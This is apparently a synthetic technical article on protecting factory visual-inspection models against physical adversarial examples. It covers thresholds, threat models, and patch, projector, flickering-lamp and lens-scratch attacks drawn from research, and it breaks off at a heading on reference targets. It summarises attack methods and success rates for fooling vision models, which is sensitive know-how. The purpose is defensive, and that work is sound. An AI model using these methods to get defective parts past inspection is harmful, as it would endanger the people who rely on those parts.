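# Defending industrial visual inspection against physical adversarial examples: lighting control, multi-view capture and adversarial training

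## How an inspection station decides, and how a physical change can mislead it

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to decide whether a manufactured part meets its specification. Older systems apply hand-written image-processing rules. Many newer ones use learned models, usually neural networks, which cope better with new kinds of defect and with small shifts in position or light. However, a person who studies a neural network can often find a change to its input that flips the output, even though a human would hardly care about the change. When someone deliberately makes such a change to the part, its lighting or the camera, it is called a physical adversarial example. In a factory, the harmful case is a defective part that passes inspection because of one.

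A factory can defend an inspection station by controlling the light and the camera, photographing each part from more directions, or using adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked versions of its own training images. Researchers have tested most of these defences on road signs, faces and household objects, or on inspection images that they altered by computer, and much less on working production lines. How well their results apply to a production line depends on what they attacked and how, so it helps to know how a station reaches its decision.

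### From part to verdict

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a production station at Bosch in India that inspects fuel-injector needles and has all the usual components. A motorised fixture turns each needle through a full circle, stopping every 20 degrees, and an LED bar lights the polished metal. At each of the 18 stops, two cameras with different lenses take one picture each, one of the seat (the end with the sealing line) and one of the shaft, giving 36 images per part. A programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs production machinery, synchronises the fixture and the cameras.

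Two models then process the images. One outlines possible defects on the seat and gives each a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1; the station discards detections below 0.50. The other labels each shaft image as good or as showing a bent or misaligned needle. Finally, the fusion rule combines the results from all views into one pass or reject decision. The station rejects the needle if three shaft images are bad, or if a single seat defect in any view remains after the station applies ten written rules that Bosch took from its existing quality standards. One of these rules excludes any mark no larger than 8 × 8 pixels.

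On a test set of 380 needles, the station caught all 104 defective ones. The ten rules cut the number of good needles it rejected from 159 to 30, out of 276. Zero misses in 104 is still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 3 percent, and the test included no attempts to fool the station. The seat model is much weaker than the station as a whole. On single images, it found only 37 percent of the defects that human annotators had marked, because reflections on polished metal hide a flaw from one angle and reveal it from another.

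Other products need different arrangements. *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a station built for a small electrical switch with two rows of pins. It photographs all six sides, using two camera and lens sets because the long and short sides need different depths of field. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) lists conveyor belts for fast inspection of small goods, rails for large precision parts, turntables for all-round views and robot arms for awkward shapes, with lighting that suits the material. Manufacturers generally shut out daylight and use lamps inside the equipment, according to *Analysis of Training Deep Learning Models for PCB Defect Detection* (2023), a study of printed circuit boards co-written by researchers at Hyundai Mobis.

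### Threshold, escapes and false rejects

Most inspection models produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose a higher score means "more likely defective" and the station rejects every part at or above the threshold. The station can err by passing a defective part (an escape) or rejecting a good one (a false reject). The counts below are for an invented batch of 100 defective and 1,000 good parts, but the pattern is general.

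| Reject at or above | Escapes (of 100 defective) | False rejects (of 1,000 good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 8 |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the factory needs a better model, better images or better rules. The Bosch station cut its false rejects without changing its thresholds.

Published studies calculate error rates with different denominators. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) divides escapes by the number of defective parts, which gives the chance that a defective part gets through. *SolderNet* (Gunraj, Guerrier and colleagues, 2022), a study of solder joints, divides both escapes and false rejects by the number of all samples. On that basis, its most accurate model has an escape rate of 3.9 percent and a false-reject rate of 5.0 percent.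 About 61 percent of the study's images show defective joints, so the same results mean that roughly 6 percent of defective joints escape and 13 percent of good joints are rejected.

Pfab and Rothering set a target for their decision threshold in advance. Their model re-checks circuit boards that a first machine has flagged, and it must let through at most 1 percent of truly defective boards while clearing at least 40 percent of the false alarms. They criticise earlier work that appears to have chosen its threshold on the same data used to report the result. A factory can't do this, because it has to set the threshold before it sees new parts. A threshold that works best on one set of data may not suit another. In *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026), the best threshold for the top-ranked method ranged from 0.42 to 0.78 depending on how the researchers split their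 data. Gunraj and colleagues propose a middle band, in which uncertain joints go to a human operator.

An attacker must bring a defective part's score below the threshold to get the part accepted. If the part scores 0.85, its score needs a small reduction when the threshold is 0.8 and a very large one when it is 0.2. A factory can therefore make attacks harder by lowering the threshold, but in the table above this means rejecting 192 more good parts per thousand, and a strong attack may still succeed.

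### Kinds of model and ways to evade them

Evasion is the general name for changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives the wrong output. What counts as wrong depends on the model.

A defect classifier, such as the Bosch shaft model, gives one label or score to a whole image or to a crop around one component. To evade it, an attacker must push the "defective" score below the threshold.

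A defect detector reports the location, size and type of each defect. The obvious way to evade it is to make the detection disappear, but a physical change can also leave the detection in place and alter its reported size or category to one that the station's rules tolerate. On one part of the Bosch seat, a grinding mark of up to 40 × 30 pixels can pass, whereas other marks must stay within 28 × 28, so a wrong category could be enough to get a defective part accepted. Anyone testing such a station has to record the final verdict on the part as well as the detector's output.

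An anomaly detector learns mainly from good parts and scores how far a new image departs from them. PatchCore, a widely used example, stores features from images of good parts and compares each new image with that store. Factories like this approach because defects are rare and varied. To evade the detector, an attacker has to make a defective part's image resemble those of good parts. A garish sticker would tend to raise the score unless the attacker had optimised it against that detector, so the approach gives some protection against crude attacks but not against careful ones. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that a detector trained without defects is vulnerable because it has also not been trained on attacked defects.

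### From altered pixels to altered objects

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. The earliest were digital perturbations, which change the pixels of an image file directly, without passing through a camera. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, with δ too small for a person to notice.

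A physical attack happens earlier, before or during image capture. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, include changes to the object, such as a patch on a road sign, and interference with the imaging itself, such as a transparent film in front of the lens. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the image that finally reaches the model as

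$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$$

M is manufacture, which turns the computed pattern into ink, material or light. R is re-capture by the camera, and c is the lighting, angle, distance and blur at that moment. Each step degrades the pattern. A coarse printer drops fine detail, paper absorbs ink unevenly, and the lens and sensor blur and discretise what is left. Changes in distance and viewing angle also weaken the pattern (*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, 2025). Faint digital perturbations often do not survive these losses, so physical attackers tend to use bolder patterns in a limited area, such as a visible printed region called an adversarial patch. The attacker needs access only to the scene in front of the camera, not to the image file or the station's computer.

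Factory conditions can degrade an image without anyone intending it. The circuit-board study lists blur from small vibrations in close-up imaging, drift in the lamps, dirt on the lens and image compression. All of these can degrade both an attacker's pattern and the image of a real defect.

Printed attacks go back to 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper, photographed them nearly straight on with a phone, and found that they still caused errors. In the same year, Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. Brown and colleagues soon introduced the adversarial patch, which an attacker could place in almost any scene.

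### Designing for a range of conditions

A pattern that works only from one exact position is of little use against a camera that moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method they call expectation over transformation. The attacker first writes down the range of conditions under which the camera may capture the object, and then searches for one pattern that works well on average over the whole range. In symbols, the attacker looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

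$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

T is the range of conditions, and t is one condition drawn from it, such as a particular rotation and brightness. P(y_t | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to y_t, the answer the attacker wants, when it receives the altered object x′ under that condition. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original x, again on average, and the weight λ sets how heavily that difference counts. At each step of the search, a computer draws new conditions and adjusts the pattern for them.

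Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 3D-printed objects, with patterns designed to work under a range of conditions, including any rotation, brightness from half to double, and errors of up to 30 percent in each colour channel. They photographed a printed turtle 100 times from different viewpoints. The model labelled it a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. A baseball patterned to be labelled "espresso" was less effective, with the model giving that label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the correct one in 10. The same objects without the patterns caused no errors. The results show that such objects can exist, but they don't measure how often one would fool an inspection station, because the model was a general-purpose image classifier and the team had full access to it.

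To make a pattern work across a wider range of conditions, an attacker generally has to change the object more visibly, and if the range is too wide, no pattern will work. The pattern is also not guaranteed to work outside the range the attacker chose. Both limits matter for anything a factory might do with lights and cameras.

A typical station holds the part in a fixture, under known lamps and at a known distance. These conditions make defects easier to find, but an attacker who knows them can optimise for almost a single view, and a smaller change may then be enough. With extra views or changing light, one alteration has to work under all the conditions that count towards the verdict. A light setting the attacker did not know about may produce an image outside the range the attack was optimised for. But once the attacker learns that the station varies its images at random, they can include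 that variation in T like any other condition. Athalye and colleagues report that attacks built this way defeated several defences that relied on random changes to the input.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Any robustness result depends on how much the attacker is assumed to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works internally, but may be able to submit images or parts and observe the outcome. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. Real attackers often know less than white-box tests assume, but these tests show the worst case. A defence tested only against attackers unaware of it has not been tested thoroughly.

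Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. In inspection, the count should include only defective parts that the station rejects when nobody interferes. The Bosch seat model missed 63 percent of marked defects in single images, so if those misses were counted, an "attack" that did nothing would succeed 63 percent of the time.

Clean performance is measured on images that nobody has attacked, and robust performance is measured under an attack of a stated type and strength. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of either because it counts escapes and false rejects together. For example, *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) reports that one digital attack lowered an inspection classifier's accuracy to 84 percent, but a reader cannot tell from that figure how many of the errors were escapes.

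Papers on anomaly detectors usually report AUROC, the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect ranking gives 100 percent. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models but rather misleading for running a line. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) tested PatchCore on VAD, a set of production images with more than 20 types of real defect. Its AUROC was 88.0 percent, but even without an attacker, when the threshold was set so that 2 percent of defective parts escaped, it passed only 16.5 percent of the good parts and would have rejected the rest.

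Researchers state the strength of a digital attack as a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most the attack may change any pixel. A common value is 8 steps out of 255, about 3 percent of the full brightness range. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests budgets from 0 to 16 steps. At 8 steps, the defence component that best told defective images from good ones reached a robust AUROC of 78.4 percent on one public set of inspection images and 62.5 percent on another, where guessing would score 50 percent. A printed patch is not limited to such a budget and can turn a white pixel black anywhere in the area it covers. Good performance at 8 steps is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand a sticker, and even weaker evidence that it can withstand a lamp being moved.

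## Deciding who could interfere and what they can reach

To plan for interference by people such as a supplier who varnishes parts or a technician who cleans the lens, a factory needs a threat model, a short written statement of who might attack a station, what result they want, what they can reach and what they know. It helps the factory decide which defences are worth paying for, and it gives whoever later tests the station a definite attacker to imitate. A pixel budget is little help here because it describes someone who edits image files.

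At the Bosch needle station, for example, the threat model starts with the harm, which is that a needle with a defective seat passes inspection. The factory then follows a needle from delivery to verdict and lists everyone who can touch the needle, the lamp or the cameras, including cleaners and outside service staff. For each of them, it records what they could learn about the model and how much they could change before somebody noticed. The threat model explicitly excludes anyone who can edit the threshold, the ten rules or the model file, because that person doesn't need a physical attack and ordinary computer security has to deal with them.

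An invented entry might read: "A needle supplier wants needles with seat defects to pass inspection. The supplier can treat any part of the surface as long as the needle still fits the fixture, learns the verdict on 500 needles a month, and has never seen the model." Each detail is specific enough for a colleague to dispute and a tester to act on.

Data poisoning is a separate threat from evasion because it corrupts the training data before the model is used. In *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), false labels caused serious errors with less than 12 percent of the training data compromised, while altered images had little effect.

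### Four attackers and three points of access

A supplier makes genuine parts and loses money when the customer rejects them. A counterfeiter makes or relabels parts that are not genuine. An insider works at the station or services it, and a visitor has a few unsupervised minutes there. Each might reach the part, the light path (the lamps and whatever lies between lamp, part and lens) or the camera, including its lens, cover and mount.

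These people's knowledge of the model matters as much as their physical access. About 55 percent of the attacks on vision and speech systems catalogued in *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing such risks, are white-box, meaning they assume full knowledge of the model. In a factory, only an insider is likely to have that knowledge.

NIST describes two ways for outsiders to get around this. They can train a substitute model on similar images, design the attack against it and hope it also works on the real one. Or they can submit inputs to the real model and learn from its outputs, even if it returns only the final label. Recent methods of the second kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure is for digital inputs, which take almost no effort to submit. A supplier who is told which parts failed also gets labels, but each query uses up a finished part and may take days,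 and a run of strangely marked rejects would attract attention. The factory can slow this further by reporting rejects per batch and keeping scores private.

The table applies this to a station like Bosch's. Its entries are judgements, and a factory should replace them with its own.

| Attacker | Point of access | Realistic knowledge of the model | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Part | Verdicts on delivered parts; a substitute model | Extra views, adversarial training, second check before release |
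| Supplier | Light path | The same; access only through the part's finish, such as a glossier coating | Varied lighting, extra views |
| Supplier | Camera | No access, unless the supplier also services the station | Supervised servicing |
| Counterfeiter | Part | Little beyond the genuine part and public models | Second check, including non-visual tests |
| Counterfeiter | Light path | Little; access only through the part's finish | Varied lighting, extra views |
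| Counterfeiter | Camera | No access | None needed |
| Insider | Part | Up to full knowledge, including threshold and rules | Adversarial training, second check by a different person |
| Insider | Light path | Up to full, plus exact lamp settings | Locked enclosure, regular images of a reference part |
| Insider | Camera | Up to full, plus lens and exposure settings | Sealed camera, lens inspection, reference images |
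| Visitor | Part | What a glance or a photograph reveals | Second check before release |
| Visitor | Light path | Visible lamp positions | Locked enclosure |
| Visitor | Camera | Camera type from its label; a substitute model | Sealed camera, lens inspection |

The insider is the hardest case because one person may have both full knowledge and access to all three points. Physical barriers and divided duties protect against an insider more than a better model does. The supplier knows less but can alter thousands of parts before they reach the building, and locking the station would not prevent that.

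### Evidence that someone could alter the part

An attacker might disguise an adversarial mark as ordinary damage. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on road signs in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*. They trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs until it could add realistic cracks, rust, fading and dirt to a clean one. The attack varies the numbers that control how the damage looks, tracks the sign classifier's confidence and stops when the label changes. The attacker needs to see the classifier's scores but not its inner workings.

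Irshad and colleagues attacked eight classifiers by adding damage to images of signs, in digital tests that counted any wrong label as a success. The average success rate was 91 percent on one set of signs and 93 percent on another. When they designed the damage against one classifier and tried it on the other seven, the average fell to 45 to 64 percent on the first set and 28 to 41 percent on the second. An outsider who has only a substitute model is in this weaker position. Thirty-two people rated how natural the images looked on a five-point scale, and the attacked signs scored 3.66, compared with 4.17 for real ones.

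The physical evidence is much more limited. The team printed clean and attacked versions of a 50 speed-limit sign and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. The attacked sign fooled the classifier in the examples they show, but they give no success rate. They printed pictures of damage instead of damaging a real sign, so the test doesn't establish that anyone could scratch or corrode metal accurately enough.

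Disguising an attack as wear is harder on an inspected part than on a road sign. Worn signs are common, but inspection stations look for wear on new parts, so a supplier who adds scratch-like marks to a defective part may raise its defect score. The marks would have to stay within what the inspection rules tolerate. At Bosch, they would have to be no larger than 8 × 8 pixels or pass for permitted grinding marks.

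In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) tested a conspicuous patch, which does not need to look realistic, on industrial equipment. Their robot, a Universal Robots UR10e, used a camera on its gripper and an object detector to find a card in a person's hand and take it. The attackers could read the detector's parameters and the program that turned detections into commands, but they could not change either. They could only stick a printed patch on the card.

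The robot closed its gripper only after the card's reported position had stayed the same for two seconds, so a momentary error was not enough for an attack to succeed. Jia and colleagues therefore optimised the patch on 50 images with different cards, backgrounds and hands, varied its size and position, and corrected for the printer's colour errors. In 40 physical trials, a patch designed only to disrupt the card's reported position succeeded in 18 of 20. A patch designed to send the gripper to the person's hand succeeded in 5 of 20, although the gripper still missed the card in the other 15.

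The trials show that a printed pattern can defeat a whole machine, including the logic that runs after the model. How much of that carries over to inspection depends on the station. If any missed detection lets a part through, the higher figure is the closer comparison, because the first kind of patch often stopped the detector from finding the card at all. If the attacker has to make a defect look like a particular smaller or milder one, the lower figure is closer. Both figures come from tasks other than inspection, with attackers who had full knowledge and used a patch that Jia and colleagues admit is easy to notice. A worker who loads parts by hand would probably see it, but a fully automatic line might have nobody watching.

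### Evidence that someone could alter the camera

An attacker who tampers with a camera once can affect every later image. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, studied small scratches on a lens or its protective cover. A scratch does little in ordinary light, but a bright, compact light shining through it produces a streak across the image. The attacker chooses the angle and position of two scratches so that the streak falls where it will mislead the model. The attacker needs a short time alone with the camera, approximate lens and sensor data, and a similar model to practise on.

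The attacked models estimated the distance to vehicles from a single image. In simulated tests on 892 frames of driving footage, optimised scratches made vehicles appear up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent farther away. On the model with the 32 percent shift, random scratches moved the average estimate by only about 3 percent under the same conditions.

In a physical test, He and colleagues mounted two synchronised industrial cameras one above the other, each behind an identical cover, and engraved one cover. As a car drove towards the cameras, the engraving distorted the distance estimate most at about 20 metres, where the scratched camera's estimate was roughly 26 metres in the strongest case. At night with the car's lights off, the same cover changed the average estimate by less than 2 percent. Acrylic and glass covers behaved similarly. In a separate test, they scratched one lens of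 a commercial stereo camera, and the system reported a surface 21 metres away as being 2 metres away. A second view therefore doesn't automatically protect a station, which matters for any fusion rule.

He and colleagues did not test defect detection, and a factory differs from a road in ways that both help and hinder the attacker. The station's fixed geometry would help, and polished metal produces the bright highlights that trigger the streak. But diffuse lighting weakens the effect, and with enough bright points the streaks overlap and mask the intended pattern. A streak that recurs on every part would also appear on good ones, where it could cause false rejects and reveal the scratch, whereas on the road it stays hidden until there is a suitable light.

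Attackers can also target the light path, for example with projectors or lamps that flicker in step with the camera's readout. The lighting controls in the next section deal with these attacks.

The nearest evidence on insiders from a working factory involves a ventilation fan rather than a camera. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) interfered with the fan at a Greek fibre plant during scheduled downtime. Their changes included misaligning a sensor, loosening fastenings and unbalancing the rotor. Fault-diagnosis models that relied on vibration, current and temperature readings then misclassified the machine's condition. The team chose these changes because they resemble common maintenance mistakes, and did not optimise them against the models. A factory may be unable to tell sabotage from careless maintenance, so its controls should detect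 that a lamp or camera has changed, whatever the cause.

### Documented attacks and cheaper frauds

None of the sources that collect real incidents records a physical adversarial example used against factory inspection. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning describes prominent real-world cases of evasion in face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection. The identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else in the second half of 2020. In the phishing case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

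In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen (2024) searched six incident databases in November 2023 for reliably reported events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused real harm. Six incidents met all the criteria, and none took place in a factory. The most costly was a fraud in China in which attackers got past a tax system's face recognition and collected $77 million through false invoices. Another 27 incidents partly met the criteria, and these were mostly demonstrations by people with no malicious purpose.

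Factory entries in AI incident databases tend not to involve attacks on visual inspection. The AI Incident Database's *Manufacturing Robot Failure Caused Factory Worker's Death in India* describes a sensor fault, and the OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) describes a robot that moved erratically near workers. Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021) is closer in method, but it reports a research demonstration.

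The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that they don't happen. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that victims may hide incidents to protect their reputation, that reports may sit in private databases, and that a keyword search can miss them. A factory that finds a missed defect will also usually blame the model or the lighting, and may never check for tampering. Still, the pattern outside factories is fairly consistent. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence" of documented cases in which malicious actors caused harm in production systems with adversarial examples computed from a model's gradients. People who attack vision systems mostly use crude tricks instead.

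Crude tricks are available in factories as well. Someone can paint or polish over a defect, submit good samples in place of the real batch, or change the inspection record afterwards. Counterfeiters can simply sell copies. Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Hack Explained*, describe a man convicted in 2010 over cloned Cisco network components meant for US military use in Iraq. (Their main example, a Bloomberg report of spy chips hidden on server boards, is much shakier, since Amazon, Apple and the board maker Supermicro all denied it.)

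For most attackers, ordinary fraud achieves more for less effort than an adversarial pattern. Painting over a crack can deceive a human inspector as well as a model, and it requires no knowledge of either. It may also keep working after the factory retrains the model, whereas retraining could make an optimised pattern ineffective. Swapping samples avoids having to fool the camera, but it works only where the customer inspects a sample rather than every part. Altering records can clear a whole batch at once, though it requires access to them and may leave traces in a log.

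A supplier has more reason to use a physical adversarial example when a station inspects every part, stores every image and protects its records, because there are fewer other ways to get a part through with a defect too large to paint over. The attack would leave an authentic record of the machine passing the part, and the missed defect would look like an ordinary model error. The supplier would still have to apply the adversarial pattern to each defective part, and anyone who picked one up could see both the pattern and the defect.

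This comparison should affect what a factory buys first. Having a second person or a different instrument re-examine a random share of passed parts can expose paint, swapped samples and adversarial patterns. Adversarial training addresses only the patterns, so it makes most sense at stations where the simpler frauds are already difficult.

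## Controlling the light and the camera

An attacker using light against an inspection station has to get it onto the part or into the lens while the camera is recording. A factory can make this difficult with fairly ordinary machine-vision equipment, such as covers, flash lamps, filters and a different type of shutter. The same equipment does much less against a pattern printed on the part, because the station's own lamps light the pattern too.

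### Attacks that use only light

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, fooled image classifiers by shining a projector at objects they never touched. A projector can't simply display a computed pattern, because it distorts brightness, the surface reflects some colours better than others, and the room adds its own light. They therefore modelled the colour that the camera records at each point as

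$$g = V\,M(f) + b$$

Here f is the colour sent to the projector, M is the projector's brightness response, V is a 3 × 3 matrix describing how the surface and camera mix colours at that point, and b is the background light. Six calibration photographs per scene were enough to estimate these terms. The attack then searches for a change in the recorded image that fools the classifier and that the projector can produce.

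The team knew everything about the classifiers and ran 64 attacks on four objects, with each attack aimed at a particular wrong label. Of these, 31 (48 percent) succeeded. All 16 attacks on a cardigan worked, compared with 8 of 16 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Reflective or strongly coloured surfaces are difficult to attack because the projector can change their recorded colour only slightly. Polished metal parts may therefore be hard targets, although the team did get a metal stop sign classified as a speed limit sign.

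None of these objects was an inspected part. The attack might be easier in one respect on a production line, where a fixture holds every part in the same place and one calibration could work for many parts. The projected pattern was visible in all the tests, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that it has to be visible.

A flickering lamp can do something similar without anyone noticing. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row, each row starting slightly later than the one above. If a lamp flickers too fast for the eye to follow, some rows catch it bright and others catch it dark, so the image contains stripes that nobody in the room can see. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, computed flicker signals whose stripes changed a classifier's answer. The lamp's contribution to row y is proportional to

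$$A_y = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} f(s_y+u)\,du$$

where s_y is the moment row y starts recording, τ is the exposure time, and f(s_y + u) is the lamp's brightness u seconds after that moment. This is just the lamp's average brightness while the row is open. A long exposure averages over many flickers and gives every row nearly the same value, whereas a short one preserves the stripes.

In the physical tests, a pair of coloured LEDs lit a coffee mug while a phone photographed it from different positions. The classifier gave the target label, "perfume", in 84 percent of 167 photographs at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72 percent of 194 photographs at 1/750. In a separate test of exposure times, the attack succeeded about 94 percent of the time at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250.

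Sayles and colleagues could not use stripes to make the classifier output whatever label they chose, so they first looked for wrong labels that the stripes tended to produce and then targeted one of those. Someone attacking an inspection station needs the specific label "good", which stripes may not readily produce.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks*, also list attacks that use laser beams, shadows and infrared LEDs.

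### Keeping outside light out of the image

A simplified description of the sensor shows where each control acts. Leaving out noise, the equation in Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, gives the value of a raw pixel as

$$I = B + \kappa \min\Big(e_s,\ \sum_{\lambda} e(\lambda)\Big)$$

B is the reading in complete darkness. The sum adds up the electrons that light of each wavelength λ releases during the exposure. e_s is the most electrons the pixel can hold, and κ is the gain, an amplification applied afterwards. An enclosure or a shorter exposure reduces the electrons from outside light, and a filter removes wavelengths from the sum. Gain can't separate the station's light from the attacker's, because it amplifies both equally.

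An opaque enclosure is the simplest control, and it protects against projectors, lasers, shadows and flickering room lamps. It also hides the station's flashes from anyone trying to synchronise with them. However, most enclosures have openings for parts to enter and leave, and they don't protect against a light source planted inside.

The station's own lamps need protection too. Sayles and colleagues suggest that an attacker might take over an LED bulb and use it to produce the stripes. Their attack worked best when the attacker's lamp supplied most of the light, and in a dark enclosure the station's lamps supply nearly all the light. A factory should therefore keep the lamp controller off the general network, and could check each flash with a separate light sensor.

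Strobing reduces how much of the outside light that still gets in is recorded by the camera. The lamp fires a short, intense flash, and the shutter opens only for that moment. If a station cuts its exposure from 5 milliseconds to 50 microseconds, the sensor collects 100 times less steady outside light. A narrow-band filter matched to the lamp's colour might pass 5 percent of the outside light, which is a further 20-fold reduction. Together, the two measures reduce it by a factor of 2,000.

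In half of their projector attacks, Gnanasambandam and colleagues allowed a pixel to change by at most 5 percent of the full range, or about 13 steps out of 255. If a steady projector changed a pixel by 13 steps in the original station, it would change it by less than a hundredth of a step in the modified one, far too little to register. The attacker would need a projector roughly 2,000 times brighter to produce the same change. The factory needs a stronger lamp, because the flash must deliver in 50 microseconds the light that the old lamp delivered in 5 milliseconds.

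The factor of 2,000 applies only to steady, broad-spectrum light. The short exposure gives no protection against an attacker's light that flashes in sync with the strobe, and the filter barely reduces light whose colour lies inside its band.

| What the attacker uses | Reduction from short exposure | Reduction from filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady white light | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Steady light inside the filter band | 100 | about 1 | about 100 |
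| White light synchronised with the strobe | about 1 | 20 | about 20 |
| Synchronised light inside the band | about 1 | about 1 | almost none |
| Pattern printed on the part | none | none | none |

To synchronise with the flash, an attacker needs to see it or tap its trigger signal. A visitor would struggle to do either at an enclosed station, but a service technician might manage both. The printed pattern needs no light source of its own. A filter changes how the pattern looks because the camera then records how strongly each ink reflects a single colour, but an attacker who knows that colour can choose inks to suit it.

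Filters work best when the attacker's light lies well outside the band they pass. Fang and colleagues describe an attack that used infrared LEDs to mislead face recognition, and note that an infrared-cut filter effectively removes it. Many colour cameras already contain such a filter, but a monochrome camera may not, so this is worth checking before buying one.

Polarisers deal with a narrower problem, glare. The factory puts one polarising filter over the lamp and another, turned by 90 degrees, over the lens. Mirror-like reflections mostly keep their polarisation, so the second filter blocks them. Light that scatters from a matte surface loses its polarisation, and about half of it gets through. This could reduce the effect of a glossy coating that a supplier applied to hide a defect under reflections.

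Polarisers also increase outside light's share of the image unless the factory uses a brighter lamp. Two filters weaken the station's scattered light by about a factor of four, but unpolarised outside light passes through only the second and loses about half. On polished metal, mirror-like reflection may also make scratches visible, so removing it could let more defective parts through. Polarisers don't remove ink, and published measurements of their effect on adversarial patterns are hard to find.

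### Shutter, exposure and gain

A short exposure on its own can make a station more vulnerable, since the stripe attack worked best at short exposures. A global shutter prevents the stripes by exposing all rows at the same time, so every row receives the same amount of light from a flickering lamp. The attacker's light still reaches the sensor, but *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) explains that this leaves only a simple blinding attack, which can spoil an image. A station can cope with that by rejecting or retaking unreadable images.

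Strobing needs a global shutter anyway. The phone in the stripe experiments had a sensor with 3,024 rows and took about 10 microseconds to move from one row to the next, so the last row started its exposure about 30 milliseconds after the first. With a 50-microsecond exposure, only about five rows are open at any moment, and a single short flash would leave almost the whole image black. Keeping every row open for more than 30 milliseconds would allow the flash to fire while they are all open, but it would let in outside light for at least 600 times as long as a 50-microsecond flash lasts.

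A global-shutter camera costs more, and according to *They See Me Rollin'* the extra cost rises steeply when a manufacturer retrofits existing systems. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the alternative of exposing the rows in a shuffled order, which scatters the attacker's stripes across the image. The scattered light still disturbs the picture, so a factory choosing a new camera would do better to buy one with a global shutter.

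Next, the factory should fix exposure time, gain and colour balance. Automatic exposure responds to whatever is in view, so someone could make the part look darker by placing a bright object at the edge of the frame. Automatic settings also hide tampering. If someone dims a lamp by a third, an automatic camera compensates and the picture looks almost normal, whereas a camera with fixed settings produces an obviously darker one.

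In high-dynamic-range modes, the camera automatically merges several exposures into one image. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes an attack called FLASH that uses pulsed light to degrade the merged image, and tests it on physical cameras, including one made for driver assistance. A station with controlled lighting rarely needs these modes and can turn them off.

Some recent research instead lets software adjust the camera to suit the model. *JOCA* (2025) predicts the exposure time and gain for the next frame from the current one, and *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) selects settings separately for each model and scene. This is useful where changes in the light can't be controlled, such as outdoors, but at an inspection station it would give an attacker one more thing to influence.

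*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) compares automatic exposure with 27 manual settings and identifies the manual setting that gives the highest accuracy. A factory installing an inspection station could photograph a set of good and defective parts under a similar grid of settings, choose the best one, and lock it before production starts.

Fixed camera settings do not stop a projected pattern. The pattern that Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800 worked from ISO 200 to 1600 and failed only at 3200, where many pixels had saturated (reached their maximum value). As a defence, they suggest keeping an object's key features close to saturation or constantly lighting the object with known patterns, but they tested neither. Near-saturation seems a poor choice for inspection because it could hide faint scratches as well as an attacker's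 light.

### Reference targets and drift

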